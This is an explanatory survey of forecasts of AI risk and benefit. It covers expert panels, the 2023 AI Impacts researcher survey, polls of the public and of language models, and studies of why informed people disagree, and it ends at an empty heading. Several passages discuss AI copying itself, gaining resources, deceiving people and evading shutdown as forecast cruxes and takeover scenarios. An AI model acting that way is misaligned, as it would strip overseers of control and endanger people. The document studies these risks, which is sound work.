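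Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's mid-2025 and spring 2026 ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

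### A question about other panellists

One early result drew criticism because the report misdescribed the survey question. The first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A panellist could answer 30% for the slow scenario whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would pick it.

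The pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* how far such answers can be from a person's own view. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The question about the percentage of panellists is even further removed from the expert's own view, since it asks for a share of people, not a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it, so nobody knows how many of the answers were about AI progress.

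The institute corrected the report within weeks. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question itself because the institute can score it in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding questions that can be scored, which would have kept the accuracy check without losing the experts' own opinions.

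Bouchard had also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have pushed answers upward. That scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's writers replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The objection applies more to robots than to software, since AI can now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

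### Risks and benefits in mid-2026

In two waves in mid-2026, respondents forecast the harms and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June), and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10 (16 June to 7 July). In both waves, respondents made one set of forecasts assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

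| Median expert forecast | Wave | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 9 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | 9 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 10 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 10 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

US life expectancy is now 79, and the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. With rapid progress, the median expert also expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%. Yet experts expected life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the medians for 2040 were between 5.5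 and 5.6, whatever the speed of progress.

The median expert thought there was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%. Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Without assuming a particular speed of progress, they gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

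The tournament's AI experts had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, using the same threshold and without assuming rapid progress. The panel's figure is lower even under the assumption of rapid progress. Opinions may have changed since 2022, but the panel also recruited a different set of experts, including many economists and policy specialists.

### Why the medians do not cancel out

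The extra ten years of life can't be compared directly with the extra eight percentage points of risk, because they have no common unit and the catastrophe question sets no upper limit on deaths. Eight more points of risk mean an expected loss of between 0.8% of the world's population, if every such catastrophe kills only a tenth of people, and 8%, if every one kills everybody. Neither wave included the later generations that matter on an impersonal view.

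The forecast of 95 years also leaves out the risk. It is for period life expectancy, the average age newborns would reach if one year's death rates never changed. A disaster in 2060 could kill a third of all Americans and still leave life expectancy at 95 in 2100, and after extinction there would be no death rates to measure. Even someone who sees a 10% chance of a ruined world will have a median forecast near 95 if the other 90% of their probability is on life expectancies around that age.

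The median expert on risk and the median expert on benefits may also be different people. Suppose three experts could rate benefits and harms on the same scale, and they rated the benefits of rapid progress at 2, 10 and 12, and the harms at 3, 11 and 1. The median benefit is 10 and the median harm is 3, which suggests a net gain of 7. But the first two experts each expect a net loss of 1, and only the third expects a gain. To find out what the panel thinks on balance, the institute would have to weigh benefits against harms for each expert before taking a median.

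Even a correct balance for each scenario would not settle whether to speed AI up, because the scenarios may differ in more than the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues described this problem before the panel existed, using the example of mask mandates during the Covid pandemic. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is severe. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation. Some of the difference between 2% and 10% may come from those conditions, so slowing AI down without changing them might reduce the risk by less than eight percentage points.

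## Surveys of researchers, the public and language models

Surveys reach many more people than forecasting panels, but they usually give respondents only a few minutes and no reward for accuracy. The results depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are worded.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest survey of its kind. The survey asked respondents to assume that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The answers come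 from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example people flourishing much more than before | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, so the medians cannot be read as one person's probability distribution.

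About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years.

The survey had no question about how good or bad the extreme outcomes would be. Someone who assigned the mean probabilities to those two outcomes and ignored all others would expect a net gain unless the harm from the extremely bad one was more than about 2.6 times the benefit from the extremely good one.

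### Three versions of the extinction question

Respondents also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and time span in the question | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
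| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People quote both 14.4% and 16.2% as the survey's mean, but only the 14.4% figure has the 100-year limit. All three means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the question about control should have produced a lower figure than the general one. It produced a higher one, as it had in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size would rarely differ by 3.2 points by chance. Naming a cause may have made the event easier to picture and so seem more likely.

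The 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes does not fit these figures either, although nearly all the same people answered both kinds of question. Anyone who considers permanent disempowerment extremely bad should give "extremely bad" outcomes at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment, especially after assuming that very powerful AI will exist. The figure may be lower because people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to think about the other four.

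Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median for a very divided group, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

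### Who took part

Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. The median risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little, and 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. The overall median of 5% therefore cannot be explained by a higher response rate among people who had long worried about AI.

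People who write 5% may also mean something much smaller, since the public's estimates fell steeply when people answered in odds. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%. This is a good answer to the complaint about rounding, but researchers might still form a different opinion after seeing examples of rare events.

The survey is strong evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no particular skill at forecasting or at predicting how governments will react, and their answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%.

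Opinions may also have changed since 2023. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in March 2026, according to a comment on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page for betting on what the survey would find. The news site Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% of them expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is a share of respondents, so its closeness to the 9% mean probability from 2023 is a coincidence.

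### Safety leaders and selection

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not name AI as the cause, so the answers could also reflect nuclear war and other dangers. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

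People who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it, and this alone can produce a large difference between groups' average estimates. Suppose 90 of every 100 AI researchers put the risk at 5% and the other ten put it at 50%. The mean is 9.5%. If the ten are nine times as likely to go into safety work, they will make up half of the safety field, and its mean will be 27.5%, even though nobody has changed their estimate. Selection can also lower a group's average, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may decide not to become an AI researcher.

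Safety specialists may also be more worried because they know more about the dangers. A single survey cannot separate the effects of knowledge and selection. Selection may be even stronger among people who choose to attend a talk on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the researchers' general question.

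### A lower threshold for catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of harm from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons, deceiving people or copying itself. With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

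These numbers look higher than the researchers' 5% and cover a much shorter period, but they refer to a far less extreme event. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure.

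The 18 risks also overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Treating the risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, but because they overlap, the study is better suited to ranking them than to producing a total. The experts also saw each other's answers, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately.

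### Asking the language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the researchers' general question. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and Kauk averaged five runs.

| Answers to the general question | 1,321 researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
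| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' answers also agreed on the cause, with 88% naming loss of control over AI, ahead of competitive pressure, organisational failures and malicious use.

The 241 answers are not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the 2023 survey and articles about it, and their developers train them further in similar ways. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Treating the answers as independent would give their average a margin of error of only about half a percentage point, which is too small. The small spread between models doesn't rule out an error they all share, because such an error would not change the spread.

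Under a standard formula, *n* correlated answers are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two answers. If *r* were 0.5, the 241 models' answers would be equivalent to about two independent answers. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even if it were 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about ten.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. Kauk thinks capable models may be starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the study could not test this. Newer models agreed with each other more closely without giving higher estimates, and extra reasoning hardly changed the answers. Training some models without any published estimates, then asking them the same question,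 would help to show where the 10% comes from. Until someone does that, that figure should not count as a further expert opinion alongside the surveys. Kauk also warns that chatbots may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

### How much risk the public would accept

Several polls in September 2026 asked the public about the trade-off between AI's risks and benefits. The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. It asked whether to pause development to reduce risks, because AI is already good enough, or to continue developing more powerful AI for its significant benefits. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% in each country chose the pause, and 31% to 40% chose to continue. In addition, 55% to 65% saw at least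 a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

American polls with other wordings also found more support for caution than for speed:

- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.
- In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% wanted it to go faster, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*.
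- Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* gives 68% in favour and 25% against.

The researchers in the 2023 survey were more evenly divided. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

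Many people would also give up a national advantage for safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. In several of the six countries Politico polled, a majority would accept falling behind for a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But almost half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

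Alarming news about AI in September, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, may have affected the answers. The effect on general attitudes was probably modest, since the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%.

None of these polls asked people for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but would accept only 0.1% would choose a pause, and so would someone who puts it at 30% but would accept only 20%. A third person might think the risk is tiny but expect too little benefit to justify it. Pollsters could measure the cutoff by describing the same benefits to everyone, quoting a different risk to each randomly chosen group, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and seeing where support for going ahead falls below half.

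## Studies of why informed people disagree

Surveys and panels measure how much people's estimates differ but do little to explain why. Three studies have tried to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts argue with each other for two months, three business-school researchers analysed the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, and a Harvard physicist polled an audience before and after a talk about the danger from AI.

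### Two months of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

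| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. But this narrow definition explains little of the gap, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period.

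The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that the two sides didn't understand each other. To test this, the institute arranged a call every two weeks between each participant and someone from the other group, and asked them to summarise one another's views. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. Sceptics could explain why an AI might seek resources whatever its goals, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. A few people still felt misunderstood, but after so many hours, ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for such a large gap.

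Similar stubbornness occurs in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How the institute measured a crux

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. The institute therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Staff and participants proposed about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions, one of which ran to 2070. They estimated the chance of each event and the risk if it happened, and the researchers calculated the estimate of the risk if it didn't.

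A strong crux needs a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise her estimate would fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates average 20%, as they must if she is consistent. She should therefore expect no change on average, but she can expect to become less uncertain.

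For a probability *p*, a standard measure of uncertainty is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's uncertainty is 0.217 now, and would be 0.258 if the answer is yes and 0.189 if it is no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.213, so the question removes about 2% of her uncertainty on average. This is a good score by the study's standards, since the best question resolving by 2030 had a median score of 2.4% among the concerned and 1.2% among the sceptics.

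| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
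| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The top question for each group was whether people who think like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants assumed something important must have happened if people they trusted had changed their minds, rather than planning to defer to anyone. Some popular topics made no difference to the median estimate in either group, including American economic growth averaging 4% a year and compulsory government testing of AI.

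The question about evading shutdown narrowed the gap between the groups the most. The researchers had in mind tests by METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities. For example, a sceptic given the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

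Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than at the start. Hope for agreement therefore rests mostly on concerned people becoming less worried if years pass without the warning signs they expect.

On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, any single question resolving by 2030 would explain only about 5 to 10% of the gap. This is partly because someone who puts the probability at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance to later putting it at 1% or higher. Several surprises at once might close more of the gap, but the institute did not ask how people would react to them.

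The answers were also unstable. Concerned participants first said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would put their risk estimate at 37%. When they had an hour to think about a version of the question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

### Different expectations for the longer run

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450 and three sceptics answered "never".

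Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that businesses would take a long time to adopt the technology. They also saw no strong reason to think an AI's goals would require everyone's death. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development, that it could act through people without needing robots, and that almost any goal would lead it to seek the resources humans use.

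The gap shrank when the institute asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

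These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The groups disagree about more than timing. Their estimates of total risk in the bottom row are similar, at 40% and 30%, but are made up of different disasters. The median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. Sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%, for human misuse of AI making life much worse.

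The groups also disagreed about who had to prove their case. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted real examples of AI doing harm.

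### Breaking arguments into premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same divide in *Why They Disagree* without bringing anyone together. They first released the paper in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technology leaders.

Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a "root"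 if it would remain after the others had been settled.

One pair is the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people's own AI assistants will block attacks by hostile systems. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control is impossible and that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable. At root, they disagreed about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up (a forecast), whether many good AI systems can make a failure recoverable (a causal claim), and whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to disasters of this kind (a factual claim).

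| Kind of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts and causal claims together make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements over extinction, six times the share for values. Definitions account for the rest. The method seems able to detect conflicts over values, since they made up a third of the disagreements about AI companions, where guests argued over what counts as a real relationship.

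Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements by type. The sample is also smaller than the thousands of pairs suggest, because the pairs come from only 193 arguments and the same argument appears in many of them. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, and still found an excess of causal disagreements of between 6 and 17 percentage points.

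The low share for values should be interpreted more cautiously. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about how controllable the danger is, which should not depend on people's values. Two guests who both put the risk at 10% but disagreed about whether the benefits justified it might not have been counted as disagreeing about extinction. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their finding, but it has the same limitation because its central question was about a probability.

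### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of about 180 people answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. The poll repeated the 2023 survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

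The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the bands were wide and 54 people stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean, calculated from the band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
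| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People at all levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, so differences in starting point don't explain why newcomers moved more. The fall among experts comes from only two people and may be due to chance.

The audience was self-selected, and 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and the second poll came right after the event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change the estimates of people new to the subject, but it does not show that those estimates become more accurate.

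### What new evidence could change

Arguments had little effect on people who already knew them. Three-quarters of the Harvard audience members who knew a great deal about the subject did not change their answer, and most participants in the collaboration did not change theirs by much. New evidence is more likely to change minds, especially about forecasts. People will learn over time whether AI improves gradually and whether evaluators find that it can evade shutdown. Experiments can test some causal claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes AI seek power, but nobody can safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

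Different views about the burden of proof limit how far shared evidence can bring people to agree. Suppose two people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, and both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises their estimates to 1% and 77% and triples the gap between them. Equally strong evidence against a catastrophe would instead lower their estimates to 0.01% and 3%, bringing them much closer in percentage points. To move the sceptic from 0.1% to 25%, evidence would have to be more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

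None of the three studies measured how much risk people would accept in return for AI's benefits, so they don't show how much people's values divide them over what to do. People who give low estimates of the risk are not always relaxed about it. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

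## The dispute over whether such probabilities should guide policy

If a government agreed with the sceptic who wanted the same policies at 1% and at 25%, it would have little use for a precise estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) had become a subject of public alarm, and said that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

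### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, to a model, or to their own judgement. Car insurers use past cases. Their estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which earlier drivers they compare that driver with, but it is still accurate enough to set a price. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these is much evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

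Researchers have a good model of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The danger from AI depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either. Step-by-step models such as Carlsmith's do not solve this problem, because their authors still have to judge the probability of each step.

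The probabilities therefore rest on judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants' written explanations contained few quantitative models. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

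Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on everyday questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, each would need to answer around a hundred million questions before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher. Under the Brier score, each would need to answer around a trillion.

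These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Organisers could therefore ask about many rare events to identify people who exaggerate small risks. They still wouldn't know whether skill at predicting coups or dam failures carries over to AI, so the lack of similar past cases is the stronger objection.

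Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, so people who are unsure have a reason to avoid very low answers. But the rule does not reward exaggeration, because someone who thinks that 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%. An expected-value calculation uses the same number, so a decision-maker has no reason to correct it downwards.

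### Democratic legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts AI owes people an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds that people can ignore. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greater when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. For example, a ban on openly released AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. The government would have to ask them to accept this harm because of a speculative future risk.

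For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They discuss at length why estimates might be too high and leave aside why they might be too low. However, if development continues, people who reject a company's low estimate of the risk still have to live with that risk, just as people who reject a high estimate would have to live with a ban.

The argument is narrower than the essay's title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic research on the probability of extinction, or to companies using such estimates privately. They largely accept that people can, in principle, give probabilities to one-off events. They also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead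 anyone.

They do not want governments to ignore the risk either. They favour policies that make sense under a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, who studies ways of estimating AI risk, replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published the essay. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

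### Numbers or words

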